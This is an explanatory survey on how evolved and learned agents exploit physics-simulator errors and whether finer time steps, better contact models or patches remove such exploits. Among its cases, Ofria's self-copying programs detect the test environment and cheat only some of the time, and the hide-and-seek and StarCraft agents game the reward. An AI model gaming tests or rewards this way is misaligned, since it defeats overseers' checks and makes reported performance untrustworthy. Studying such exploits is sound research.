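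Lehman and colleagues later described an exploit that the 2013 paper does not mention. To save computing time, the simulator used larger time steps for robots it estimated to be more stable, and it treated robots with many voxels as less stable. Evolution produced robots of only a few voxels, which received large time steps. Their lowest voxels sank into the ground between updates and the contact force pushed them back up, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

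In the Euler formula, the error depends on the product ωh. Sims's swimmers increased ω by twitching faster. Cheney's robots could increase h instead, because the simulator set the time step according to their bodies. Making time steps smaller overall does not fix this if the optimizer can influence the rule that sets them.

The simulator, VoxCad, already used the better integrator. Hiller and Lipson (2012), in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*, call its method "double Euler integration", but their equations update the position with the new momentum, which makes it semi-implicit. They chose it over Runge-Kutta because Runge-Kutta's predictive steps work poorly with large numbers of voxels and with friction that alternately sticks and slips. They also added damping between neighbouring voxels, partly to stop numerical errors from building up.

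The floor model was much cruder. A very stiff floor would have forced the whole simulation to take smaller steps, so Hiller and Lipson made the floor under each voxel only as stiff as the voxel itself. They acknowledged that this let voxels sink significantly into the floor in some cases, but considered the behavior qualitatively appropriate.

A simple calculation shows how such a floor can supply energy. Suppose a single voxel of mass m bounces on a spring floor of stiffness k, simulated by semi-implicit Euler with time step h and no gravity or damping. One bounce can add or remove up to about (ωh)²/4 of the voxel's kinetic energy, where ω = √(k/m), depending on when landing and take-off occur relative to the updates. At ωh = 0.5 that is about 6%. Over bounces with random timing, the gains and losses roughly cancel, so checking the average would reveal little error. But if every trial starts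 in the same state and takes the same steps, the timing is repeatable, and evolution can select bodies whose bounces happen to gain energy. Halving the time step cuts the largest gain per bounce to a quarter, so a robot would need about four times as many bounces per second to gain energy as quickly.

The published time-step rule differs from the one in the anecdote. Hiller and Lipson keep the step below 1/(2πω_max), where ω_max is the highest natural frequency of any bond between two voxels. This rule doesn't depend on the number of voxels, although a small robot might still get a longer step if it had no stiff bonds. The rule keeps ωh below about 0.16, which would limit the gain in the simple bouncing model to about 0.6% per bounce. Cheney's team may have used a modified version of the simulator, or the anecdote may simplify what happened.

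Validation would not have exposed the fault either. Hiller and Lipson tested VoxCad on beams clamped at one end. For a thin beam, the simulated deflection was 0.822 millimetres and the theoretical value 0.823. The first six vibration frequencies were 4% to 10% above theory. These are good results for a fast simulator, but the beams never touched the floor, so the tests did not cover floor contact.

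Lehman and colleagues list three patches:

- The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, so that a bounce returned less energy.
- They raised the minimum size of a robot, so that evolution could no longer use the smallest bodies to get the largest steps.
- They adjusted the time-step calculation to reduce ground penetration.

Only the last patch made the time-stepping finer. The extra damping changed the contact model, and the minimum size limited which robots evolution could produce, excluding any legitimate designs with very few voxels along with the exploits. Because the team applied all three patches, the case does not show whether smaller time steps alone would have been enough to remove the exploits.

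### Checkerboards in structural design

Structural engineers meet the same problem in topology optimization, which finds where to put a limited amount of material so that a structure such as a bridge or bracket bends as little as possible under a given load. The program divides the available space into N elements, makes each one solid or empty, and scores the design by its compliance. Compliance is roughly how far the structure gives way under the load, so lower is stiffer. These optimizers usually improve one design repeatedly instead of breeding a population, but they also keep changes that improve the score.

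Many early optimized designs contained checkerboard regions of alternating solid and empty squares. Sigmund and Petersson (1998), in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, recall that researchers once believed these regions were some kind of optimal microstructure. Díaz and Sigmund (1995) compared the computed stiffness of a checkerboard with that of the same material spread evenly, and found the checkerboard's stiffness artificially high.

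The error comes from how simple elements bend. For a four-node element, the program calculates the movement of the corners and interpolates everything in between. In a real checkerboard, the solid squares would touch only at their corners and could flex there easily. The checkerboard is a true exploit because the simple element cannot represent that concentrated deformation, so the program treats the joints as much stiffer than they are.

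A finer mesh does not remove the checkerboard's false stiffness. In two dimensions, the stiffness of a square element does not depend on its size, so a checkerboard of smaller squares has exactly the same false stiffness as one of larger squares. Rerunning the optimizer on the finer mesh can produce a smaller checkerboard. Sims's swimmers, by contrast, would have had to twitch faster to make up for a smaller time step.

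A finer mesh can expose an exploit in a finished design. If an engineer keeps the old checkerboard and divides each of its squares into four smaller elements, the additional nodes let the solid squares deform near their corners, and the computed stiffness falls. But the same refinement may not prevent an exploit if the optimizer can change the design in response.

Higher-order elements address the error more directly. An element with eight or nine nodes can bend in more complicated ways. Sigmund and Petersson report that these elements mostly prevent checkerboards in homogenization, a common approach that lets the optimizer use composite materials with fine internal structure. They prevent checkerboards less reliably in the popular SIMP method (Solid Isotropic Material with Penalization), and they take substantially more computing time.

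SIMP allows each element an intermediate density ρ between 0 and 1 and sets its stiffness to ρ^p times that of solid material. A penalty power p above 1 makes intermediate densities a poor use of material, which pushes the design towards solid and empty elements. In one example from Díaz and Sigmund, eight- or nine-node elements prevented checkerboards only when p was below 2.29. At that value, a uniform region of half-density material has about 20% of the stiffness of solid material. A higher p weakens this alternative to a checkerboard further, so the checkerboard can presumably still score better even after the better elements have reduced its false stiffness.

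Sigmund and Petersson warn against smoothing the final picture, which hides the checkerboard without fixing the faulty calculation. In 1998, many commercial programs smoothed the picture automatically.

### Why a finer mesh brings finer structure

Removing checkerboards still leaves a problem that looks like the exploit has moved. Sigmund and Petersson show a standard test beam that SIMP designed with 600 elements and again with 5,400. The finer mesh gave a different beam with many more thin members, when it should have given a more accurate version of the same beam with smoother edges.

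For a fixed amount of material, replacing a few large holes with many small ones generally makes a structure stiffer. Any design made of solid and empty regions can therefore usually be improved by dividing it more finely, so no best design exists and the problem is ill-posed. A coarse mesh hides this because it cannot represent holes smaller than one element. As the mesh becomes finer, the optimizer finds designs that really are stiffer under the exact equations, so the improvement is not a numerical error.

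By the definition used here, these designs are not exploits. If somebody could manufacture the tiny holes accurately, the real structure would be stiffer too, so the reality gap would stay small. The fault is in the task, as with Sims's falling towers, because the engineer wanted something a workshop could make but asked only for stiffness. (A real material may also stop behaving like a uniform solid at very small scales, and the model would then be wrong as well.)

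Some fine structure also appears because different designs perform equally well. When a structure only has to resist a pull in one direction, one thick bar is exactly as good as several thin bars with the same total area. A finer mesh makes the thin bars possible but doesn't make them better, so the optimizer may return either design, even with more accurate arithmetic.

Engineers can make the problem solvable by enlarging or restricting the set of designs. Enlarging it means allowing composites with microscopic structure, which gives the problem a solution but usually not one that is easy to manufacture. Sigmund and Petersson describe several ways to restrict it instead:

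- A perimeter limit caps the total length of all the edges, including the edges of holes. It guarantees that a solution exists, but can still allow very thin bars in places.
- A local gradient limit caps how sharply density can change from point to point. It also comes with a proof, but adds up to 2N constraints, or 10,800 for the beam with 5,400 elements, which they consider too slow for practical design.
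- A mesh-independent filter averages the information that guides the optimizer over a neighbourhood of fixed physical size, so features smaller than that tend to disappear. It was easy to program and worked well, but in 1998 nobody had proved that it made the problem solvable.

Bourdin (2001), in *Filters in topology optimization*, proved that solutions exist and finite-element approximations converge for a related filter that averages the density itself.

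Once such a restriction is in place, a finer mesh also helps against checkerboards. Sigmund and Petersson explain that, for the restrictions with convergence proofs, refinement makes checkerboards arbitrarily weak because the smallest permitted feature eventually spans many elements. Similarly, when a robot's motors have a top speed, smaller time steps eventually resolve even its fastest motion. In both cases the extra resolution works because the candidates cannot keep getting finer or faster as the resolution increases.

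Comparing the winning designs from two meshes is an unreliable way to find numerical errors. Topology optimization has many local optima (designs that no small change improves), and Sigmund and Petersson note that a small difference in the starting settings or the number of elements can drastically change the result. Two winners may therefore differ even if neither exploits a numerical error. Refinement may also miss good designs. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) points out that earlier convergence arguments do not guarantee that finer meshes can approximate every isolated optimum.

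## Do more accurate models of contact, motors and materials remove exploits?

Smaller time steps and finer meshes solve a model's equations more exactly, but the equations may be wrong. In robot simulators, the doubtful equations are mostly those for contact, motors and materials. Better equations can remove exploits that changing the time step would not affect. However, every common contact model simplifies the physics to save computation, so switching models can also replace one exploitable error with another.

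### What engines give up to compute contact

Most robot simulators treat bodies as rigid, or nearly so. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, list three laws that contact between rigid bodies should obey:

- Under the Signorini condition, surfaces can push each other apart but never pull, and the force vanishes as soon as they separate.
- Under Coulomb's law, friction cannot exceed μ times the force pressing the surfaces together, where μ is the friction coefficient.
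- Under the maximum dissipation principle, friction on a sliding point acts straight against the motion and removes energy as fast as Coulomb's law allows.

Together these laws form a nonlinear complementarity problem, in which the contact force and the speed of separation cannot both be above zero. The problem is hard because the forces determine whether a point will stick, slide or lift off, but they also depend on which of these happens. Popular engines therefore relax at least one law. Le Lidec and colleagues rebuilt the main methods inside one program, so that any differences would come from the contact calculation, and tested them on a cube sliding across a plane.

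| Contact model | Engines that use it | What it gives up | Effect on the sliding cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction pyramid | Bullet, ODE, PhysX, DART | Equal friction limits in all directions | Drifts sideways |
| Cone complementarity | MuJoCo, Drake | The Signorini condition | Bounces |
| RaiSim's model | RaiSim | Maximum dissipation | Loses too little energy |
| Full problem | Some research simulators | None of the three laws | Loses almost exactly the right energy |

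An optimizer could exploit the corners of the friction pyramid. Coulomb's law limits friction to a circle of radius μN, where N is the force pressing the surfaces together. The simplest pyramid replaces the circle with a square drawn around it, whose corners are √2μN from the centre. A robot that pushes off along a diagonal can therefore get up to 41% more grip than it should. With an eight-sided limit, the excess at the corners falls to about 8%, and with sixteen sides to about 2%, but each extra side adds computation. An optimizer can still turn the robot towards the nearest corner, so adding sides moves the exploit and reduces the grip it gains.

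Cone complementarity uses a round friction limit, which has no corners. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) note in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* that many widely used simulators rely on this method. However, it makes a sliding body interact with the floor from a distance of hμv, where h is the time step and v the sliding speed. With h = 0.01 seconds, μ = 0.5 and v = 2 metres per second, that distance is 1 centimetre. The floor can also push on a foot that is already moving away, which adds energy that a real floor would not supply. Smaller time steps shrink the distance, but an optimizer could offset a halved step by making the robot slide twice as fast, up to its top speed. Le Lidec and colleagues say that roboticists still disagree about whether this error matters. They measured it on a cube, which has no controller that could be optimized to exploit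 it.

RaiSim restores the Signorini condition, but friction then no longer acts directly against the motion, and the simulated cube slides too fast. Solving the full problem keeps all three laws but makes solver failures matter more. Several popular solvers handle contact points one at a time and can run out of iterations before the forces are consistent with each other. Le Lidec and colleagues caused this failure by stacking a 1,000-kilogram cube on a one-gram cube. An optimizer that can choose the masses of a robot's parts might propose a similarly extreme difference in mass, even though no engineer would build it.

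Engines also differ in whether contact is hard or soft. A hard constraint allows no overlap between objects, while a soft one allows a little and pushes them apart like a spring. MuJoCo softens contact to speed up the calculation and guarantee a single answer. Le Lidec and colleagues argue that the amount of softening has no physical justification. MuJoCo also softens friction, so a foot that should stay still may oscillate. Drake's softening has a more physical basis.

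Even exact contact laws can leave some forces undetermined. When a rigid four-legged robot stands still, its weight could be divided among its feet in many ways without changing its motion. Beker and colleagues discuss the solver's role in selecting among such solutions. Le Lidec and colleagues found that some solvers produced forces that stretched a simulated cube from within, and warn that these forces may not match what real sensors would measure. A controller that reads simulated foot forces could come to depend on the solver's arbitrary selection.

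### More solver effort can make a false contact worse

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines simulated robots that appeared to drop objects they had already put down correctly. In one trial, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go, and the can shot out at 22 metres per second.

The cause was a threshold in PhysX's collision detection, which mishandled very small triangles such as those in a basket's thin wall. PhysX typically reported an overlap of about 2 centimetres between pieces that were really about 1.5 centimetres apart. It treats contact as hard, so it removed the whole overlap within one 4-millisecond step, which requires a speed of about 5 metres per second.

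They then placed the can in 300 resting positions without a robot, and PhysX threw it out in 91% of them. Adding solver iterations normally makes the answer more precise, but here it raised the typical exit speed from 8.8 to 16.8 metres per second because the solver was enforcing a contact that did not exist. MuJoCo threw the can in only 5% of positions because its softer contact model spread the correction over about 39 milliseconds.

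Correcting the threshold worked much better than treating the symptom by capping the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping bodies. With the corrected threshold, a controller called LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials on five tasks with thin-walled containers, compared with 89 before, and the number of trials with ejections fell from 12 to none. Capping the separation speed throughout each trial reduced success on one basket task from 90% to 50%.

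This bug mostly hurt the controllers. In the original evaluation, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on these tasks included an ejection. Nineteen of its successes also included one, partly because ejected cans sometimes land back in the basket. Ten of those 19 failed when the team replayed the same movements with the ejection suppressed, though the replay is an imperfect test because the robot may have chosen its later movements in response to the ejection. The study audited finished controllers and did not train any to seek ejections, but an optimizer that rewarded long throws could easily have exploited the bug.

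Zhou and colleagues also cite a 2015 comparison of five engines by Erez, Tassa and Todorov as evidence that engines give different results for the same scenes. When results differ, at least one engine must be wrong, but only measurements can show which.

### Comparing simulated impacts with real ones

In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared three simulators with 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each simulator, they searched for the friction, stiffness and damping values that best reproduced the recordings. A separate test on a tilted surface had measured the friction coefficient as 0.18.

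| Simulator | Average position error (% of cube width) | Average rotation error (degrees) | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 | 16.5 | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 | 21.7 | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9 | 16.5 | 0.36 |

All three reproduced the general motion well. Time steps shorter than about 0.7 milliseconds did not improve any of them, so the remaining errors probably came from the models and their parameters.

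As the friction column shows, Bullet fits the tosses best with twice the measured friction, probably because the false value compensates for something else that Bullet models badly during an impact. If so, a simulated robot pushing steadily along the same floor, with no impact to compensate for, would have twice its real grip. Calibrating friction to the tosses would then have created an error that an optimizer could exploit in other tasks.

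The simulators handled bouncing poorly. Drake and Bullet produced too little bounce, so the simulated cube occasionally slid where the real one hopped and landed on a different face. The cube bounced more in MuJoCo, but its impacts were softer and it sank further into the table. Too little bounce would make a simulator underestimate how well a hopping robot performs, while an impact that loses energy too slowly could create exploits.

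Acosta and colleagues also compared Drake and MuJoCo with 22 landings by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Over the 50 milliseconds around each landing, both simulators closely predicted how quickly the body slowed down. They were less accurate when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, and made the body twist too sharply. A real foot touches the ground over an area and can resist twisting, while the simulated feet touched only at separate points. This error again makes the simulated robot less capable than the real one, so an optimizer would avoid heel-first landings that a real Cassie could manage.

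Acosta and colleagues conclude that simulators can be suitable for designing and checking controllers for motions that involve impacts. That seems fair for impacts like these, but all three simulators predicted certain tosses poorly, often ones in which the cube hit the table on an edge or corner. Nobody chose the tosses to maximize a score, whereas an optimizer could produce such impacts repeatedly if the error raised its score.

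### Motors that respond too well

A simulated motor often produces the requested force immediately, while a real one responds late and imprecisely. Even a short delay can turn a good controller into a bad one. Suppose a controller steadies a swinging limb by commanding a torque of −c·v, which opposes the limb's velocity v. If the motor responds after a delay τ, the torque at time t is −c·v(t − τ). For a limb swinging at ω radians per second with a peak velocity V, the average power that the motor supplies is

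−½cV²·cos(ωτ).

Without a delay, the motor's power is always negative, so it removes energy and the limb settles. Once the swing's angular frequency ω times the delay τ exceeds π/2, the power becomes positive and the motor drives the swing it was meant to brake. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, that happens above 12.5 swings per second. A fast, twitchy controller would therefore score highly in a simulator with instant motors but shake a real robot.

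Adding the correct delay makes such controllers fail in simulation too. Twitching a little faster could offset a smaller time step, but it makes the delay problem worse because it increases ωτ. If the simulated delay is 10 milliseconds and the real one is 20, however, controllers that act between 12.5 and 25 times per second still look stable in simulation and fail on the robot. In that case, better motor modelling has narrowed the range where exploits can occur but has not eliminated it.

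Roboticists have modelled motors from data for years. According to *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022), Tan and colleagues (2018) trained legged robots in a simulator that included measured characteristics of their hardware, while Hwangbo and colleagues (2019) trained theirs with actuation noise learned from data. Truong and colleagues warn that such corrections may not hold for motions beyond those in the recorded data, so teams often have to collect data and retrain several times.

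*Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (Antonova and Cruciani, 2017) gives an example, from a task called pivoting, of what happens without a good model of control. In pivoting, a robot holds a tool loosely between two fingers and swings its arm until the tool turns to a chosen angle. It can also tighten its grip to slow the tool.

One simple simulator modelled only a gripper, a tool and basic friction, with 10% noise in the friction values and random delays of up to 10% in the arm and finger movements. A controller trained there with reinforcement learning worked on a real Baxter robot without further adjustment. Over 30 trials with each of two tools, it succeeded about 93% of the time with the tool modelled in the simulator and about 83% with one made of a different material. Controllers trained in V-REP, a general-purpose simulator with more detailed physics, "failed completely", swinging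 the tool in random directions and dropping it.

The study gives no trial counts for the V-REP controllers. It also doesn't show that low fidelity itself helped, because the simple simulator modeled the arm in less detail but was more realistic about how Baxter carried out commands. Antonova and Cruciani blame V-REP's oversimplified control for the failure. The added noise may also have helped by preventing a controller from relying on one exact friction value. A fairer test would have added the same delays and noise to V-REP.

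### When simplified motion beat full dynamics

Accuracy clearly helped in the wall-sliding experiments by Kadian and colleagues, where tuning the collision response made simulated scores much better predictors of real ones. If a program cancels only motion into the wall, a robot that hits it at 30 degrees keeps 87% of its speed. Careless steering then slows the robot very little in simulation, while a real robot might get stuck. The tuning removed this false advantage, although the better correlation doesn't measure the number of exploits.

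Truong and colleagues found that additional physics could instead make navigation worse. Their robots had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building with a depth camera and no map. A neural network chose the robot's speed and direction once per second, and the team trained it with two kinds of motion:

- In simplified training, the program moved the robot straight to the position its chosen speed implied. If that would cause a collision, the robot stayed where it was.
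- In full-dynamics training, another controller turned the chosen speed into forces at the leg joints 240 times per second, and the Bullet engine simulated the legs and their contact with the floor.

The team trained networks for three four-legged robots on two simulation platforms, Habitat and iGibson, with three training runs for each combination, and tested the networks on 1,100 simulated episodes. For the A1 robot, networks trained in iGibson with simplified motion succeeded in 62.1% of episodes under full dynamics, compared with 24.2% for those trained with full dynamics. Full-dynamics networks also transferred poorly between platforms, even though both use the Bullet physics engine. A1's success rate fell from 49.8% to 22.3% when the team moved a network trained in Habitat to iGibson.

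The difference between 62.1% and 24.2% is less decisive than it looks. These tests used a better leg controller that was too slow to use in training, so the full-dynamics networks also faced an unfamiliar controller. In repeat tests with the training controller, simplified training still did better in every case but one, including by 68.9% to 45.4% for the AlienGo robot trained in Habitat. The exception was the A1 robot trained in iGibson, the same case that produced the 62.1% result.

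Speed is an even bigger confound. In a longer comparison in Habitat, simplified training covered about 500 million steps in three days, while full-dynamics training covered only about 50 million in seven. The networks trained in the simplified simulator did 12 percentage points better, even when tested under full dynamics. Truong and colleagues regard the extra experience as a major reason for this result. The result is a good practical argument for a fast simulator, since teams have limited computing time, but it doesn't show that a network would learn less from each step of accurate simulation. Showing that would have required comparing both kinds of training after the same number of steps.

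They also tested the networks on a real Spot robot in an office lobby. Each network attempted five routes averaging 10 metres, and three training runs gave 15 episodes for each type of training. Networks trained with simplified motion succeeded in every episode, while those trained with full dynamics succeeded in 40% of episodes if trained in Habitat and about 67% if trained in iGibson. The differences are large, but the test covered only five routes in one building.

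Little of this looks like exploitation, which would produce high simulated scores and low real ones. The full-dynamics networks from iGibson did much better on Spot than in simulation, where they succeeded in 20% of the same episodes. Those from Habitat did worse on Spot, but the drop from 60% to 40% means only three fewer successes out of 15. Truong and colleagues observed that the full-dynamics networks commanded low speeds and often got stuck around obstacles. They suggest that the simulated legs were unstable at high speeds where Spot's were not. The inaccurate dynamics seem to have discouraged a useful behaviour rather than rewarded one that works only in simulation.

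Some added realism did help. Truong and colleagues recorded 6,000 differences between the speeds they requested from Spot and the speeds it reached, and used them to add noise to the simplified training simulation. The success rate was already 100%, but a score for taking short paths rose from about 83 to 89 out of 100. They also accept that learning to walk or to handle objects with fingers requires accurate simulation of contact. In their task, the neural network only had to choose where to go, because Spot's manufacturer had already solved walking.

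### Physical realism for robots that copy demonstrations

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how physical realism affects manipulation, where contact is harder to avoid. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, they trained a large neural network to copy simulated demonstrations of five tasks, such as stacking bowls and hitting a block with a hammer, then tested it on a real two-armed robot.

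One version of the training simulator had deliberately distorted physics. Gravity was 0.05 metres per second squared instead of 9.81, the friction coefficient was 0.001 instead of 0.5, and objects bounced slightly where they normally would not. Other versions kept the normal physics but reduced the image quality. The following totals combine the results for all five tasks.

| Training simulator | Real successes out of 1,560 | Success rate |
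|---|---|---|
| Normal physics, high-quality images | 598 | 38% |
| Distorted physics, high-quality images | 485 | 31% |
| Normal physics, medium-quality images | 453 | 29% |
| Normal physics, low-quality images | 235 | 15% |

Realistic physics helped, but realistic images helped more. The effect of physics varied greatly between tasks. Distorting the physics reduced successes with the hammer from 30 to 7 out of 260 and halved successes at picking up two bottles, but successes at stacking bowls fell only from 164 to 154.

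Robots trained in almost no gravity did surprisingly well, probably because the network was copying movements that had already worked, and many of those movements are similar whatever an object weighs. An optimizer searching freely in that simulator would find very different movements, such as flicking a bowl and letting it float into place. The study is therefore better evidence about how physics affects copying than about how it affects exploits. It also compares normal physics with absurd physics, so it doesn't show what an engineer would gain by improving an already reasonable contact model.

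### A smaller gap is different from fewer exploits

Another experiment by Jin and colleagues shows why the reality gap is a poor substitute for counting exploits. They took a network that had learned from demonstrations and continued training it with reinforcement learning in the simulator. Average success across the five tasks rose from 18.4% to 53.4% in simulation and from 5.6% to 33.4% on the real robot. The gap grew from about 13 to 20 percentage points, although the robot became six times as successful. When they also varied the simulated scenes during this training, real success reached 42.8% and the gap grew to 28 points. (The simulated and real tests used different variations of each task, so these gaps are approximate.)

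Some of the growth in the gap might come from exploits, but it could equally come from skills that work only partly on real hardware, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Jin and colleagues did not repeat the reinforcement learning with distorted physics, a test that would have shown whether worse physics gave the optimizer more false successes.

The average gap can also shrink while a rare bug survives, as in the earlier bell-curve example. Conversely, Zhou and colleagues removed a fault that could launch a can across a room by repairing a single threshold. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 721 of 780 trials before the repair and 719 after, so an average over all tasks would have made the repair look unimportant.

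A direct test would run the same optimizer on several contact models, with the same number of candidates each time, and rescore the best 100 from each run on a robot or a much more accurate model. None of the studies above did this. Friction pyramids would be a convenient place to start, because geometry limits their false grip to 41% with four sides, 8% with eight and 2% with sixteen. If exploits mostly move, the best walkers should keep pushing towards whichever corners the pyramid has. If accuracy removes exploits in practice, the best walkers should stop favouring the corners once the pyramid has enough sides that the extra grip is no longer worth the effort of turning.

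## What happens after a known exploit is patched?

Teams often improve a simulator one fault at a time. They notice an exploit, patch the error behind it and run the same optimizer again. Each patch is therefore a small natural experiment on whether exploits move. The new top-scoring solutions are sometimes legitimate and sometimes exploit another fault. The outcome seems to depend on how easily the optimizer can find the remaining faults, and on whether a legitimate solution can outscore the exploits that use them.

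### Patches that seem to have worked

When Sims bred his block creatures for jumping, some of them got off the ground by hitting their own body parts together. According to Lehman and colleagues, an error in the collision code threw a creature into the air if the corners of two body parts touched in a certain way. After Sims patched this fault and the one that propelled the twitching swimmers, evolution eventually found many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

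Lehman and colleagues don't describe the repair, but its effect would depend on how general it was. When two parts of a real body collide, they push on each other equally and gain no energy from the collision. A program that enforces both rules blocks self-striking for every body shape, while one that only forbids the particular corner contact that evolution found might leave a similar contact available.

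The robots in NERO also switched to the intended behaviour after a patch. Players put up walls to teach their robots to navigate around obstacles, but the robots wiggled up and over the walls instead. The developers fixed the engine bug that allowed this before they released the game in 2005, and the robots then walked around the walls. The intended behaviour had a good chance of replacing the exploit because walking around a wall is easy to learn and works almost as well as climbing it, so a second exploit would have had to outperform walking.

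In both cases, the only evidence is that realistic movement followed. Nobody reports checking the later winners for smaller exploits, and a creature that got 2% of its speed from a collision error would have looked realistic. For Cheney's vibrating robots, Lehman and colleagues list the patches but not what evolved afterwards.

### Patches that exposed another fault

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules called buckyballs. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the arrangement with the lowest energy in the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to prevent this, and the next search again found very low energies, this time by violating a different physical law. The physicists then ended the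 collaboration.

Counting pairs of atoms shows why physically possible structures struggled to compete. A 60-atom buckyball has 90 bonds, but 60 atoms contain 1,770 possible pairs. If a faulty model assigned each pair of overlapping atoms the energy of just one ordinary bond, the impossible arrangement would score almost 20 times better than the buckyball, and no improvement in the possible structures could close that gap. The model had presumably been validated only for arrangements that real carbon can form.

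This is the clearest anecdote of an exploit moving after a simulator's physics improved, but it covers only two rounds, and a third patch might have been enough to end the exploits. Lehman and colleagues do not say which physical law the second result broke or how long the search took.

Charles Ofria, who was studying how a population of self-copying computer programs coped with frequent mutations, needed three attempts to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The test environment stood in for the main one, much as a simulator stands in for reality, but copying speeds still rose.

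1. The programs had evolved to recognize the test's unchanging inputs and stop copying themselves while it ran. Ofria gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment.
2. The programs then began to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, after which it could copy itself faster in the main environment.
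3. Ofria finally tracked copying speeds along each family line and deleted any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. That worked.

The first repair made the test more like the target, but the second exploit still worked because one short trial is a poor measure of random behaviour. Ten independent trials would have cut the exploiting program's chance of passing from 50% to about 0.1%. But a program that performed the tasks only a tenth of the time would still pass all ten trials about 35% of the time. In this case, making the test more like the target forced the programs to cheat less often but did not stop them.

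### Running, surfing and pushing ramps through walls

The hide-and-seek experiment with the box-surfing seekers went through more rounds. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) used reinforcement learning to train two teams against each other in the MuJoCo physics engine. At each time step, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite score. Agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

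Dharna and colleagues report that the playing area had no edge in early versions. The hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall, then backed away from the seekers forever, holding the wall in front of them, and always won. The team then enclosed the area with walls and penalized agents that left it. In the published version, an agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square loses 10 points, ten times what a hider can earn in one time step.

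The agents then developed the kind of play the team had hoped for. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to get in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps away and lock them. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage, but after 380 million games the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and surf it to the shelter.

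This time the hiders countered the exploit themselves by learning to lock every box before building, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. They also got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner of the playing area at an angle that forced them through the wall. The published accounts don't show when the hiders began doing this, so it may have come before box surfing.

Only one of these three tricks clearly depended on bad physics.

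| Trick | Where the fault lay | What stopped or countered it | Would a better physics engine have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running away forever | Design: the area had no edge | Walls and a penalty | No |
| Surfing on a box | Design: agents could push themselves along without touching the ground | Hiders locked the boxes | No |
| Pushing ramps through walls | Engine: contact forces failed to hold the ramp back | Not reported | Probably |

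Dharna and colleagues call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator, but Baker and colleagues trace it to the way they let agents move. A person standing on a box can move forward only by pushing the box backward, so the two forces cancel and the pair can't start moving together without friction from the floor. The hide-and-seek program instead applied an external force F to the agent. An agent of mass m holding a box of mass M would then accelerate with it at F/(m + M), or more slowly if there is friction with the floor. Applying the force only when the agent is standing on the ground would fix this.

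The ramps, by contrast, probably went through the wall because MuJoCo's soft contacts let objects overlap slightly. A hard enough push into a corner could move a ramp so far into the wall that the engine pushed it out on the other side. Stiffer contacts or smaller time steps should make that harder. OpenAI's post about the experiment, *Emergent tool use*, says that agents often exploit either the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways.

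When Baker and colleagues removed the walls from the training games, single hiders in two of the four versions they tried went back to running away, using boxes as movable shields. This suggests that the walls had helped keep hiders from running away in the repaired environment. The hiders may have been playing legitimately, since the paper doesn't say that they left the permitted area. Still, the result shows that a change made for another purpose can bring back something close to a strategy that an earlier patch had ended.

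### What the anecdotes leave out

A second exploit followed the patch in one of the three classic cases, the carbon search, but not in the other two, Sims's jumpers and NERO. This one-in-three rate is not a reliable estimate of how often patches fail, because people choose which stories to submit, editors choose which to print, and a second exploit makes a better story.

Suppose 1,000 teams each patch an exploit and 50 of them then run into another. If 10% of those 50 teams report what happened, but only 1% of the other 950 do, the collection will contain about 5 repeat cases and 9 or 10 single ones. Repeat cases would make up about a third of the collection, although only 5% of the teams had one. The bias could also make repeat cases look rarer than they are, because a team that gives up after several exploits may have no finished project to write about.

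Even the order in which exploits appeared can be unclear. Dharna and colleagues describe agents trained to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. Some agents let their opponents' energy shields recover so they could earn more points by damaging them again. Others left the area in which the training program controlled them, and the game's own, fairly competent computer player took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues write in one passage that the second exploit appeared after the first was patched, but in another they place it in the first experiments, when agents earned no points for damage. If the latter account is right, the patch did not cause the agents to switch exploits.

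### How much search does the next exploit take?

A simple model shows why patches can have such different results. Suppose each fault in a simulator gives false points to some region of the possible candidates, the regions don't overlap, and p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the fractions of all candidates that lie in each. An optimizer that draws candidates at random will try, on average,

1/(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)

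of them before it hits an exploit. A perfect patch deletes one term from the sum. How much this helps depends on how large that term was compared with the rest, as the table shows for three imaginary simulators. It assumes that the team patches the largest region first.

| Regions in the simulator | Candidates needed with no patches | After 1 patch | After 5 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One covering 1 candidate in 1,000, and many others totalling 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 1 billion | At least 1 billion |
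| The largest covering 1 in 1,000, and each of the others a tenth the size of the one before | 900 | 9,000 | 90 million |
| 1,000 regions, each covering 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,005 |

A laboratory that tries a million candidates per run would consider the first simulator fixed after one patch. In the third simulator, even after 900 patches, the laboratory would need only about 10,000 candidates to find the next exploit, so its engineers would reasonably conclude that patches only move exploits.

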